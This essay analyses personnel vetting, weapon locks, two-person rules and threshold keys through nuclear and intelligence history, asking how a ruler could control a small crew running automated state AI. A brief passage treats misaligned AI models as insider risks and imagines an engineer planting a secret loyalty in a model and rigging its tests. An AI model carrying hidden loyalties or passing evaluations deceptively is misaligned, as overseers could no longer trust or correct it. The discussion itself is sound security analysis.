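The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022, sorts jobs by what the people in them could do. "Critical" positions are for people who have both technical knowledge and access to weapons, or who control launch codes. "Controlled" positions are for armed guards and for people with access but no technical knowledge, such as crane operators. Clerks and cooks without access are outside the program. Technical knowledge here means knowing how to arm, disable or degrade a weapon in a way that normal monitoring could miss. By that standard, an engineer who can retrain a surveillance model would be in a critical position.

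A certifying official, who must have regular personal contact with the people under review, decides whether each candidate is reliable. The official reviews a background investigation, personnel records and a medical officer's advice on the candidate's health, then interviews the candidate. Candidates also take drug tests. They must be dependable, emotionally stable and technically competent, with "allegiance to the United States" and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. If a post can't wait for the investigation, the official can grant interim certification, but two people with interim status may not form a two-person team.

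After that, the official must keep observing each person's behaviour on and off duty and can check their medical, police and credit records. Investigators repeat the background check every five years, and some people who work on nuclear command and control also face random polygraph tests. Everyone in the program must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's.

An official who has doubts about someone can suspend them for up to three months and can extend the suspension to a year. Permanent removal, called decertification, requires written reasons and a superior's approval. Some grounds make it mandatory, including selling drugs, ever having taken a drug that could cause flashbacks, and losing the official's confidence. A dictator could use the last of these to remove anyone he distrusted.

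### Who gets removed

*Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, reported that the program covered about 66,500 people in 1990. In the preceding years, officials had permanently removed less than 4 percent of participants annually, for reasons that included drug abuse, negligence, serious crimes and poor health. *Navy eyes evaluations for nuclear clearances*, a 1989 news story, reported 436 removals in 1988, including 109 for drug abuse.

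These are Cold War figures. By the end of 2016 the program covered 10,603 people, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017). The number had fallen partly because the arsenal had shrunk and partly because the Air Force had moved its guards into a separate program, which covered another 36,464 people.

In early 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards whom officials had earlier removed or rejected, and found 2,628 of them eligible. Some had recovered from medical problems. The Air Force had also been short of qualified guards, which may have made reviewers more lenient.

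Few people seem to lose these jobs for disloyalty. The Energy Department, whose laboratories design the warheads, ran a similar program. *Personnel Security Assurance Program* covers removals from it between 1992 and 2000. In most years, less than 5 percent of removals involved doubts about someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most were administrative, for reasons such as retirement or late paperwork.

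A crew of twenty that lost 4 percent of its members a year would lose eight people in a decade. They would be hard to replace, and probably none of them would be traitors.

### Colleagues who keep quiet

Supervisors can't watch everyone constantly, so the program depends on people reporting one another. A Pentagon official told GAO in the early 1990s that supervisors rarely learned of problems this way. One sailor in the program talked to colleagues about suicide, but they didn't report it because he was always "joking around". He later killed himself on guard duty. Another carried an unauthorized handgun, drank heavily and said he would have no problem killing anyone. His colleagues knew, but his supervisors didn't find out until he had killed three people and himself.

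The Defense Department then made reporting mandatory, but this did not prevent a much larger failure. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing answers to a monthly proficiency test, some by text message. Investigators had come across the cheating while looking into drug use. By the end of the month the Air Force had taken 92 officers off duty, about half the base's launch crews. In March it removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

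The officers had no plan to misuse their missiles. The pass mark was 90 percent, but many believed their careers depended on scoring 100. The case should worry a ruler because dozens of vetted people who were supposed to report one another kept the same secret because they shared a grievance. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the scandal revealed widespread career malaise in the missile force, and that commanders planned to adopt 98 percent of more than 300 suggested reforms.

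Harsh oversight had made the program worse. Two Pentagon reviews in 2014 found that units were working more to satisfy inspectors than to judge people's reliability. According to GAO, some units suspended people for every medical appointment off base, and inspectors objected to forms filled out in the wrong colour of ink. The military then cut back on inspections and records checks. Officials at one missile wing said people had become more willing to admit mistakes, though these officials had an interest in the reforms looking successful.

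### Pakistan's program

Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, the military organization that manages the country's nuclear weapons, runs a personnel reliability program partly modelled on the American one. Khalid Kidwai, who led the division from 2000 to 2013, said that about 70,000 people worked in the nuclear complex, some 2,000 of them with critical knowledge. Shaun Gregory, a British specialist on Pakistan's security, wrote in 2009 that screeners looked for Islamist sympathies, drug use, personality problems and suspicious outside contacts. He also wrote that the army chose officers for nuclear duty almost entirely from Punjab province because it thought officers from there were less likely to have links to extremists. If so, Pakistan combined American-style vetting with something close to ethnic stacking.

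Outsiders can't check how well this works. The United States spent about $100 million after 2001 to help secure the arsenal, but Pakistan would not let American officials see where much of the equipment went. Most of what outsiders know about the vetting comes from the division, which has good reason to reassure them. The division tightened its rules after A.Q. Khan sold nuclear technology abroad and a retired nuclear engineer met Osama bin Laden in August 2001.

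Screening elsewhere in Pakistan's armed forces has missed dangerous people. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) points out that serving military personnel working with al-Qaeda nearly killed President Pervez Musharraf at least twice. In September 2014, militants who included naval personnel tried to seize a frigate in Karachi. No theft of a Pakistani warhead has come to light, but that may be due as much to locks and guards as to vetting.

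### Bruce Ivins

In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people fell ill, and five of them died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

Whether Ivins mailed the anthrax letters is still disputed. The FBI matched the spores to a flask in his care, but a National Academies committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where they came from. No court has tested the rest of the case.

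The vetting failed even if he was innocent. He worked at the laboratory for nearly three decades, and another panel of experts, after studying his psychiatric records, reported in 2011 that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it.

If Ivins was guilty, testing his loyalty would not have helped much. Bunn and Sagan think the sender probably wanted to draw attention to the threat of anthrax, which would also have made Ivins's vaccine research more important. Someone with that motive could pass a loyalty test honestly, because he might believe he was helping his country.

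### Indira Gandhi's guards and other insiders

Bunn and Sagan, two American specialists in nuclear security, draw ten lessons from past failures. The first is that managers who see their staff as a carefully chosen elite tend to assume insider threats exist only elsewhere. A ruler with twenty handpicked engineers could easily make the same mistake.

In June 1984 Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, sent the army to remove Sikh separatists from the Golden Temple in Amritsar. She then received death threats, and her security staff added guards to stop an attack from outside. Officials suggested moving her Sikh guards to the outer perimeter. She refused, because she did not see how she could claim to be secular if she removed Sikhs from her house. On October 31 two of her Sikh guards killed her. One of them, Beant Singh, was a longtime guard and her favourite.

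Beant Singh may well have been loyal when he was hired, since his conflict with the prime minister arose from her own decision in June. A background check every five years can't keep up with such events. Moving the Sikh guards might have saved her, but it would also have punished guards who had no intention of harming her.

Scarce skills can also lead managers to ignore warnings. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, openly defended suicide bombers for years before he shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Officers had an incentive to keep someone with his specialty, removing him would have been a lot of work, and he was about to transfer to another base. His written evaluations were all positive. The concentration hypothesis predicts this behavior from supervisors, although Bunn and Sagan also blame poor information-sharing and a fear of seeming to discriminate against a Muslim.

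Vetting also can't protect staff from coercion. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from Northern Bank in Belfast, where the vault needed two managers to open it, by taking both managers' families hostage. If twenty people ran an automated state, a foreign government trying to control them would have only twenty families to threaten.

A study of computer sabotage cited by Bunn and Sagan found that 97 percent of the insiders had caused concern among supervisors or colleagues before they acted, and 92 percent acted after a setback at work, such as a demotion. The study covered only saboteurs, and many people who never sabotage anything also worry their colleagues or lose promotions, so these signs alone would not make saboteurs easy to spot. Bunn and Sagan likewise chose their own cases because they were failures, so the cases can show how vetting goes wrong but not how often.

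Bunn and Sagan recommend one inexpensive remedy, which is to deal with complaints, praise good work and restrain bullying bosses, since angry employees are more likely to turn on an organization and less likely to report anything suspicious. They also recommend monitoring most closely the people who know most about the security system. Robert Hanssen, for example, an FBI official who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether anyone was investigating him.

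### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

In a 2003 report on the polygraph, the National Research Council imagined giving a fairly accurate test to 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. With a cut-off low enough to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail. A higher cut-off would fail only 39 innocent people, but eight of the spies would pass.

At the same rates, the sensitive version of the test would flag about three loyal members of a crew of twenty each time the ruler used it, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 97 percent. The stricter version would produce a false alarm only about once every thirteen rounds, but it would miss four out of five spies.

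The ruler could investigate three false alarms one by one, but suspending people during the investigation, as the American program allows, would take about a seventh of the crew off duty. Dismissing them would be worse. The sensitive test catches one spy for every 200 loyal people who fail it, so firing everyone who fails makes sense only if a spy does more than 200 times as much harm as losing a loyal employee. If automation multiplied both kinds of harm by a hundred, the case for firing people would be no stronger.

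The test becomes more useful if the ruler already knows that one of the twenty is a traitor, perhaps because a secret has leaked. Someone who fails the sensitive version then has about a one in five chance of being guilty. Repeating the test may not help much, because someone who can beat it once can probably beat it again. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow.

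People who get frequent false alarms also learn to ignore real ones. In 2012 three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them.

### Reliability is not loyalty to a ruler

The American program mostly tests whether people are sober, stable, solvent and honest. Its one explicit test of loyalty concerns the United States, not the president. Obedience still matters. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of training and later discharged him.

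Pakistan's program screens more closely for political and religious beliefs, but it too seems designed to protect the weapons and the military that controls them. Musharraf resigned as president in 2008 under threat of impeachment, and Kidwai stayed in charge of the arsenal for another five years. Such continuity is reassuring for a country, but a ruler wants a crew that would stop working if someone replaced him.

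Testing for personal loyalty would also be harder, because a disloyal engineer can praise the ruler as convincingly as a loyal one. Self-reporting would probably suffer too, because an American technician who admits to a problem may lose a job but risks far less than a Stasi officer such as Werner Teske did. A dictator could still use the program's medical and financial checks to collect blackmail material, which might keep a crew obedient without making it loyal.

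### Vetting AI developers and AI systems

RAND, an American research organization, recommended in 2024 that AI companies set up insider-threat programs to protect their models from theft. More recent proposals extend vetting from staff to the AI systems themselves. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, argue that organizations will need to guard against harmful AI insiders as well as human ones, and that experience with personnel security can help. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that a model whose goals differ from its developers' intentions can pose the same risk as a disloyal official. Its *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, published in June 2026, recommends that the US government evaluate models before giving them high-stakes work and keep monitoring them afterwards.

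A ruler could test a model thousands of times, in situations nobody could stage for a human employee. But an engineer who had built a secret loyalty into it might also help design the tests, and could make sure the model passed.

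## Weapon locks that withhold authority from custodians

A government that can't be sure whom to trust can instead limit what people are able to do. Soldiers can guard, move and maintain a nuclear weapon for years without being able to set it off. Engineers call the measures that prevent them from doing so "use control". The best known is the permissive action link (PAL), a lock that keeps a weapon's custodians from arming it without a code held elsewhere. A ruler would like something similar for the state's AI systems, so that the operating crew could keep them running but not turn them against the regime.

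### American bombs on allied airfields

In the late 1950s the United States began stationing nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. American troops formally kept custody, but allied pilots sat in planes that carried the bombs. A physicist who toured the bases with members of Congress in late 1960 saw these armed planes and a single young American sentry with a rifle. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, records that officials wanted locks on the weapons in case an ally seized one or a psychotic person tried to fire one. President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to allies until plans for the locks were under way.

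In June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those with American units. In a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do, each technically harder than the last. It could stop one deranged individual, satisfy the legal requirement of US control, prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to an organized group that had captured it. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably be decisive against a lone individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. Protection against capture would need further work on weapons that destroyed themselves if tampered with.

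The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Wiesner answered that any level of command could hold the code. In an emergency, headquarters could even give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, who could then fire as readily as before. This made the locks easier for the military to accept, but a lock would take power away from custodians only as long as their superiors kept the code from them.

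Early locks blocked arming until someone entered the right numeric code. Later ones also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts, so a thief can't keep guessing.

### Always and never

The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* says that states want nuclear weapons to be usable whenever they choose and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these aims the always/never problem. Every extra approval makes unauthorized use less likely but gives an enemy another chance to prevent a launch by killing someone or cutting a cable.

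Feaver distinguished two ways to control nuclear weapons. Under assertive control, political leaders keep the codes, and often the warheads, away from the officers who would fire them. Under delegative control, those officers have everything they need to fire the weapons, and the government relies on their discipline.

Leaders who fear their own armed forces have good reason to use assertive control. China has traditionally stored warheads apart from its missiles, under a political commissar who releases them only on orders from the top. North Korea's ruling party seems to do much the same in peacetime, though there is no public evidence that its weapons have coded locks. But an American strike could kill Kim Jong Un before he gave an order, so analysts expect him to hand warheads to his commanders early in a crisis. He would then depend on their loyalty when a betrayal would hurt him most.

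Pakistan also has coded locks on its nuclear weapons. Its prime minister formally chairs the body in charge of the arsenal, but the military controls the weapons in practice. The locks therefore protect the generals from their subordinates, but they don't protect an elected government from the generals.

### Forces that did without locks

Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear secrecy, explains that President Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor, allowed several front-line commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking, because they might not have time to call Washington if Soviet tanks invaded. Until the late 1990s, crews of American missile submarines did not need codes from outside the submarine to launch.

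Britain still trusts its submarine crews not to fire their nuclear missiles without orders, since they don't need a code from London to do so. Each submarine carries a letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if Britain's leaders are dead. The armed forces resisted coded locks, and the navy once objected that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy orders. Britain has had no coup in modern times, so its officers' restraint is weak evidence of what would happen under a dictator whom many of them hated.

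The United States may also have had locks that did very little. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that every crew knew the code for unlocking Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force. He said the code was eight zeros from 1962 to 1977. The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

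Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. A 1973 manual shows the code dials normally set to eight zeros, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. According to an official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, a change in 1977 removed the code from the launch centres, so that crews would receive it only with a launch order. If that history is right, the crews had the code before 1977, so whether it was all zeros hardly matters.

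Strategic Air Command stopped letting crews have the code because it wanted to save money by using fewer crew members. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so it decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift, and it could not let an officer who was awake alone have the code. Automation would give a ruler a similar problem, since members of a smaller crew have fewer colleagues watching them. A lock could make up for some of the lost oversight.

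### A bomb in the Sahara during a putsch

On the night of April 21, 1961, four French generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers. France was preparing its fourth nuclear test at a base in the Sahara, about 1,500 kilometres away. The test's organizers had postponed it to May 1 because the device needed more work, but after the putsch began, Paris ordered them to go ahead as soon as possible.

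General Jean Thiry was in charge of the test. According to Yves Rocard, a physicist who helped found the French bomb programme, the rebel leader Maurice Challe then telephoned Thiry and asked him to keep his "little bomb" for the rebels instead of exploding it. The two men knew each other well from the air force. Witnesses disagree about whether Thiry briefly sided with Challe or was just evasive on the phone. Thiry set off the device at dawn on April 25.

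The test produced less than one kiloton, though planners had expected 6 to 18. Jadaliyya's *An Atomic “Adventure” in Empire* (2022) reports that Bruno Tertrais, a French security analyst, concluded the timing was at least partly political. He found no evidence that the rebels seriously intended to seize the device, or that scientists had weakened it on purpose.

A lock would have helped little here, because Thiry's team had to be able to set off the device to do their job. President de Gaulle removed the danger by having them detonate the device. A ruler who doubted the engineers of a surveillance system could not remove the danger this way without losing the system.

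### Moscow in August 1991

The Soviet Union had much more elaborate controls, which Blair called "much more stringent" than those of any other nuclear power (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Their hardest test came when hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev.

At 4:32 p.m. on August 18, the KGB cut all communications at Gorbachev's holiday residence in Crimea. The officers who looked after his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for authorizing a nuclear strike, lost their connection too. The next day the General Staff flew the officers and the terminal, its memory erased, to Moscow. Gorbachev did not get his link back until early on August 22, according to The Moscow Times.

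Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, and Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, had the two other terminals. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, counts both as supporters of the coup, though the Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a correction that Moiseyev's support had not been established. The system had safeguards against a launch by any one leader. Operators in Moscow also deactivated both terminals, and the commanders of the missile forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to block any orders from the plotters.

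The plotters could not take over the arsenal, but the elected leadership lost control of it for more than three days. The General Staff could apparently have launched a retaliatory strike without the president. When US senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about this on September 2, the answers did not reassure him, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

Tsypkin concludes that the weakness was political, not technical. The KGB ran the president's telephone lines, and officers who were supposed to answer only to him were too used to fearing the KGB to resist. Boris Yeltsin and Vladimir Putin seem to have left the nuclear controls alone, but they took the telephones away from the secret police, and a protection service that reports directly to the president now runs them.

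### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Moscow kept the codes, so Ukraine could not order a launch. Ukraine had officers of the missile force swear allegiance to it and looked for a way to block a launch from its soil.

In this case the lock kept a whole government from using the weapons on its territory, which is close to the fourth and hardest of Wiesner's aims. But Ukraine had factories that had built Soviet missiles and their guidance systems, and some experts thought it could have replaced the controls within a year or two. That would have taken money it didn't have, and Russia supplied much of the maintenance that kept the warheads safe. The codes gave other governments time to negotiate, and in 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads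 in return for security assurances and compensation. The last ones left in 1996.

A country that runs its ministries on AI models hosted abroad is in a weaker position than Ukraine was, since it doesn't even have the models on its territory.

### Locks for AI systems

A signing key is the nearest software equivalent of a launch code. It is a secret number that its holder uses to mark a file or command as approved. Servers can reject any file or command without a valid mark, so a technician could replace disks and repair the cooling without being able to change the model. Users of a hosted model send requests to a computer elsewhere and never have a copy of the model. The host can restrict what each user does and can shut off the service remotely, as Anthropic did after the US export order of June 2026.

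These measures should work well against guards, technicians and ordinary users, but they are weaker against the engineers who write the updates. Whoever signs an update authorizes everything the engineers have put in it, whereas a launch code authorizes a single act that everyone understands.

A weapon also stays locked nearly all the time, while a surveillance or targeting system runs all day. If an army reached the 1,000 targeting decisions an hour that American commanders hope for, a ruler who approved each one would have 3.6 seconds per decision. In practice the ruler would approve categories of action in advance, which is delegative control, and a disloyal operator could do a lot of damage within them.

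A stolen warhead still has its lock, but someone who steals a copy of a model's files can run them on other computers where nobody checks signatures, so a ruler would have to guard the files as closely as the keys.

Somebody also has to issue the keys, replace lost ones and repair the machines that check them. Suppose two members of a crew of twenty do this, and each person has the same one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of becoming disloyal as before. The chance that at least one of the two becomes disloyal is 0.2 percent a year, compared with 2 percent for the whole crew. Either of them might still be able to lock the ruler out, unless the ruler splits the key among several people. The other eighteen can still leak secrets, flee or stop working.

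A ruler might try to get around a crew that stops working. Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the American missile force, says an aircraft could launch the Minuteman missiles even if all the crews on duty had been compromised. If an AI system had both a lock to keep its crew from acting alone and a remote command route that didn't need them, the crew could neither seize the system nor stop the ruler from using it. This would be ideal for a dictator, but it would deprive everyone else of some of the last people who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

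Forethought's recommendations include computer security that holds even against an AI company's senior executives, military AI from several suppliers, and a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. These measures use the same technology as a ruler's weapon locks, but they prevent any one person, including the ruler, from having full control.

Exclusive control is also risky for the ruler. If nobody else has the code, the state could stop working when the ruler dies or falls ill, but a deputy who has a copy is the person best placed to take over. Soviet rules provided a backup nuclear terminal for the president's legal successor. In August 1991 that was Vice President Gennady Yanaev, the figurehead of that month's coup. He apparently never received it, because the officers who had to activate it waited to see who would win. Software that followed the succession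 rules might have given him access at once.

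## Two-person rules, separation of duties and compartmentalization

A ruler can hold the codes alone, share them with a deputy, or divide control among several people so that none of them can do serious harm alone. Like a weapon lock, dividing control can work even when nobody knows who is disloyal.

### What each measure prevents

A two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a critical system or to act on it alone. It is meant to prevent both sabotage and mistakes by one person. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people at almost every operation with a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who can't tell maintenance from arming doesn't qualify. In missile silos, the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, according to The President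 and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. The computing equivalent is a server that copies a protected file only after two administrators have approved the request.

A plotter might try to get around the two-person rule by faking an emergency. According to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, Air Force staff may break the rule if there is an immediate threat to people's safety or a weapon's security. Even then, nobody may use a weapon without an authenticated order.

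Separation of duties splits a sensitive task among several people so that no one can both commit a fraud and sign off on it. At many software companies, the programmer who writes a change can't also approve it. In the American nuclear program, some specialists study how a person could deliberately set off a weapon without permission, including ways around its safeguards. To keep this knowledge separate from the weapons themselves, the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) bars anyone with access to the information from two-person teams that could get at a weapon.

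Compartmentalization means giving people only the secret information their jobs require, which limits how much one spy can reveal. During the Second World War, women at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, adjusted dials on machines that enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb used in war, without knowing what the machines made. On a computer network, the administrator who runs the email servers may be unable to open the personnel files.

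### Any three of five

The simplest two-person rule, with two keys and two holders, fails if either holder falls ill. A k-of-n scheme avoids this by giving keys to n people and letting any k of them act together. An action can't go ahead with fewer than k, so any n − k + 1 holders can block it. With five holders and a threshold of three, any three can carry out or block an action.

Software can enforce a rule that several people must act together, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a three-of-five scheme, a computer picks a random parabola whose height at zero is the secret code, then gives each of the five holders a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three holders can work out the code, because three points determine a parabola. Two holders learn nothing about it, since the parabolas through their points include one for every possible height at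 zero.

Suppose each holder has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five are disloyal is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000. (There are ten ways to pick three people out of five, and five ways to pick four.) If each holder is unavailable or refuses with a probability of 5 percent, the same formula with 0.05 and 0.95 gives the chance that the scheme is blocked, about 0.1 percent.

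| Keys needed | Chance of misuse | Chance of being blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 23% |

Requiring three of five keys protects better than requiring two of two against both misuse and lost keys, but it takes five trusted people instead of two. For a given number of keyholders, requiring every key is safest against misuse but fails most often. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design such schemes, had to annul its online election because unlocking the results required parts of a key from all three trustees, and one had lost his. For the rerun it required only two.

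### Key holders who turn together

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is far too low if the five holders are likely to turn at the same time. Suppose a ruler gives all five keys to members of his own clan, which cuts each holder's chance of disloyalty from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Half of that remaining risk is personal, and the other half comes from events that would turn the whole clan against him, such as the execution of a popular cousin. The chance of misuse is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the shared risk.

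So the ruler has picked more loyal people but made the lock a hundred times weaker. The lock is only twice as safe as giving a single key to one clansman, which would carry a risk of 1 in 500.

A shared patron is just as bad, because if all five holders owe their jobs to one security chief, that chief may in effect control all five keys. A shared grievance can also lead holders to collude, as it did among the missile officers at Malmstrom who shared test answers. Living in the same compound makes holders easier to block, since one roadblock can cut off all five.

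A ruler could limit the problem by giving no clan or patron's following more than two of the five keys. No single group could then act alone or block the others, but the ruler would have to give some keys to outsiders.

Another remedy is to rotate the people who give joint approval. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests this to make collusion harder, and the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes the advice for AI companies. Rotation works much better in a big organization. If a manager pairs staff at random for every shift, two conspirators among 2,000 people have a 1.5 percent chance of working together at least once in 30 shifts. Among 20 people, the chance is 80 percent.

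### Snowden and the NSA

System administrators can often copy whatever is on the computers they run. Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, was one of about 1,000 administrators at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spy agency, according to HITB's *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access*. Between August 2012 and May 2013 he took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, according to a 2016 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general, which the National Security Archive has published.

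Edward Snowden's methods are still partly secret. The House Intelligence Committee accused him of stealing colleagues' security credentials, according to IBTimes UK's *Congressional report finds Edward Snowden did 'tremendous damage' to US*. But The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) challenges much of the committee's account and notes that censors removed much of the explanation of his methods.

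In August 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told a conference in New York that the agency was cutting its system administrators "by about 90 percent" and having machines do their work. He said people had been transferring data and securing networks, tasks that machines were probably better at (The Washington Times, 2013). He was also considering requiring two people to be present for access to certain data, according to Theatrum Belli's *Cyberespionnage : la NSA va supprimer 90% de ses administrateurs systèmes*.

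NSA director Keith Alexander's plan to cut 90 percent of the agency's system administrators made the small-crew hypothesis official policy, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about it. In *Protecting Against Leakers*, he called limiting the number of trusted people the best defense and said Alexander was doing it too late. But in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, Schneier (2013) doubted that anyone could automate 90 percent of an administrator's job. He wrote that an agency with that much computing power would need thousands of administrators, and that some of them would be whistleblowers.

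The 2016 audit suggests that he was right to doubt it. The NSA had launched 40 security measures after the leak and told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34. The auditors examined seven that dealt with privileged access, meaning more access than ordinary work requires. The agency had counted its administrators and sorted them into tiers by level of access, but it had only partly introduced two-person control of its data centres and machine rooms. The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina.

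The agency had not reduced the number of people with privileged access either. It did not know how many there were before the leak, and by the time of the audit it no longer had the spreadsheet behind the first figure it reported after the leak. In the summer of 2013 it stripped some users of their access and made them reapply, which it reported as a reduction, but the number then rose steadily. The agency also failed to reduce the number of data transfer agents, the people allowed to move files on removable media such as USB sticks. Its list of them had become corrupted in the months before the leak, and after a new count in early 2014 their number grew for at least a year.

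Separation of duties also fails if one person has permission both to access the files and to take them out of the system, because that person needs no accomplice.

The audit doesn't show whether the 90 percent cut in administrators happened, because the government blacked out the numbers before releasing it and privileged users include people other than administrators. If the cut did happen, other people with powerful access must have taken the administrators' place. The NSA called its progress "a good news story" and said that no set of measures could eliminate the risk. It also blamed a change of policy from "need to know" to "need to share", which pushed intelligence agencies to open their systems to one another.

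Two-person control remained a problem at the NSA for years, even though the agency had plenty of money and had just suffered one of the most famous leaks in history. In 2019 its inspector general was still reporting data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls (Defense One, 2019). *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (Burgess, 2022) lists the same failing, though possibly in different rooms.

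A dictator might get quicker results by threatening people, but might also get more false reports. The auditors found that the NSA had declared some measures complete when they were only partly done, even though its officials had much less to fear from admitting a delay than a dictator's officials would.

### Too few people to divide the work

Two-person control can double personnel costs, as Schneier notes. For a small crew, the shortage of people is probably worse than the expense. A control room that always needs two people takes 336 hours of work a week, which is more than eight people working 40 hours each, not counting holidays. A crew of twenty could staff two such rooms and would have about three people left for everything else.

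An automated NSA system uses rules to choose which collection sites should look for a given target, such as a phone number. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) found that the agency had too few staff to carry out two-person checks on the system consistently. The agency also lacked a tool for reviewing all the rules systematically, and some of the data behind them was inaccurate. These problems made it more likely that the NSA would send targets to sites that were not allowed to collect on them. This could happen by mistake, but a disloyal employee could also have exploited the same weaknesses.

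Separation of duties is also difficult with a small staff. An update to a surveillance model needs one person to write it and another who understands it well enough to object. If only one person on the crew can retrain the model, the second person to sign off can't properly check the update.

Compartmentalization also protects less when the crew is small. Suppose a system has ten secret parts, and two people must know each one so that work can continue if somebody leaves. In a crew of twenty, each person knows one part, and a foreign spy who wants the whole design has to recruit at least ten of them. In a crew of five, each person knows four parts, and three recruits may be enough.

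Compartmentalization is also limited because somebody has to understand how the parts fit together. At Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs, General Leslie Groves wanted to compartmentalize the scientists' work. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held open discussions instead because he thought the scientists couldn't solve the problem otherwise. The bomb worked, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who knew a great deal about its design, passed this knowledge to the Soviet Union. The dial operators at Oak Ridge could work without knowing what their work was for because it was routine. Automation takes over routine work first, so the people who remain will mostly be those who have to know a lot.

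### Access to model weights

AI companies already face a version of this problem in protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from theft. In 2024, RAND recommended that companies set up insider-threat programs and reduce the number of people authorized to access the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft goes much further. Their SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and government specialists, wants companies to be able to resist the most capable foreign intelligence services by 2028 or 2029. The draft sorts all employees into five levels by access, with the custodians of the model weights at the top. At least one custodian must take part in any joint approval of an operation on the weights, and either cryptography or an approval system should enforce this rule. Only custodians may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two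 authorized people must be there at all times.

The weights would sit in isolated "enclaves" where nobody can type in code and try it out. Staff would have to test and sign every program before it runs there. The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. With a hypothetical limit of one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to leak out. Such a limit doesn't depend on anyone's loyalty, so it should work better in a small crew than rules that need a second honest person. It wouldn't stop custodians from misusing the model inside the enclave.

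The draft says that private vetting may not be good enough against such powerful adversaries and that companies may need government help. It treats joint approval partly as a way to make up for that weakness.

A company can keep a model's weights in one building, but its researchers take the ideas behind the model with them when they leave work. RAND says in a later report that these "algorithmic insights" are harder to protect than weights because they are more widely distributed.

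### Refusing unlawful orders

A rule that requires two people to agree can let either of them refuse, but whether it does in practice depends on whom it binds. The Department of Defense's directive on nuclear weapons makes the president the sole authority for their use. Two-person rules therefore stop an officer from firing without the president's authorization, but the president can still order an attack that an adviser thinks is unlawful.

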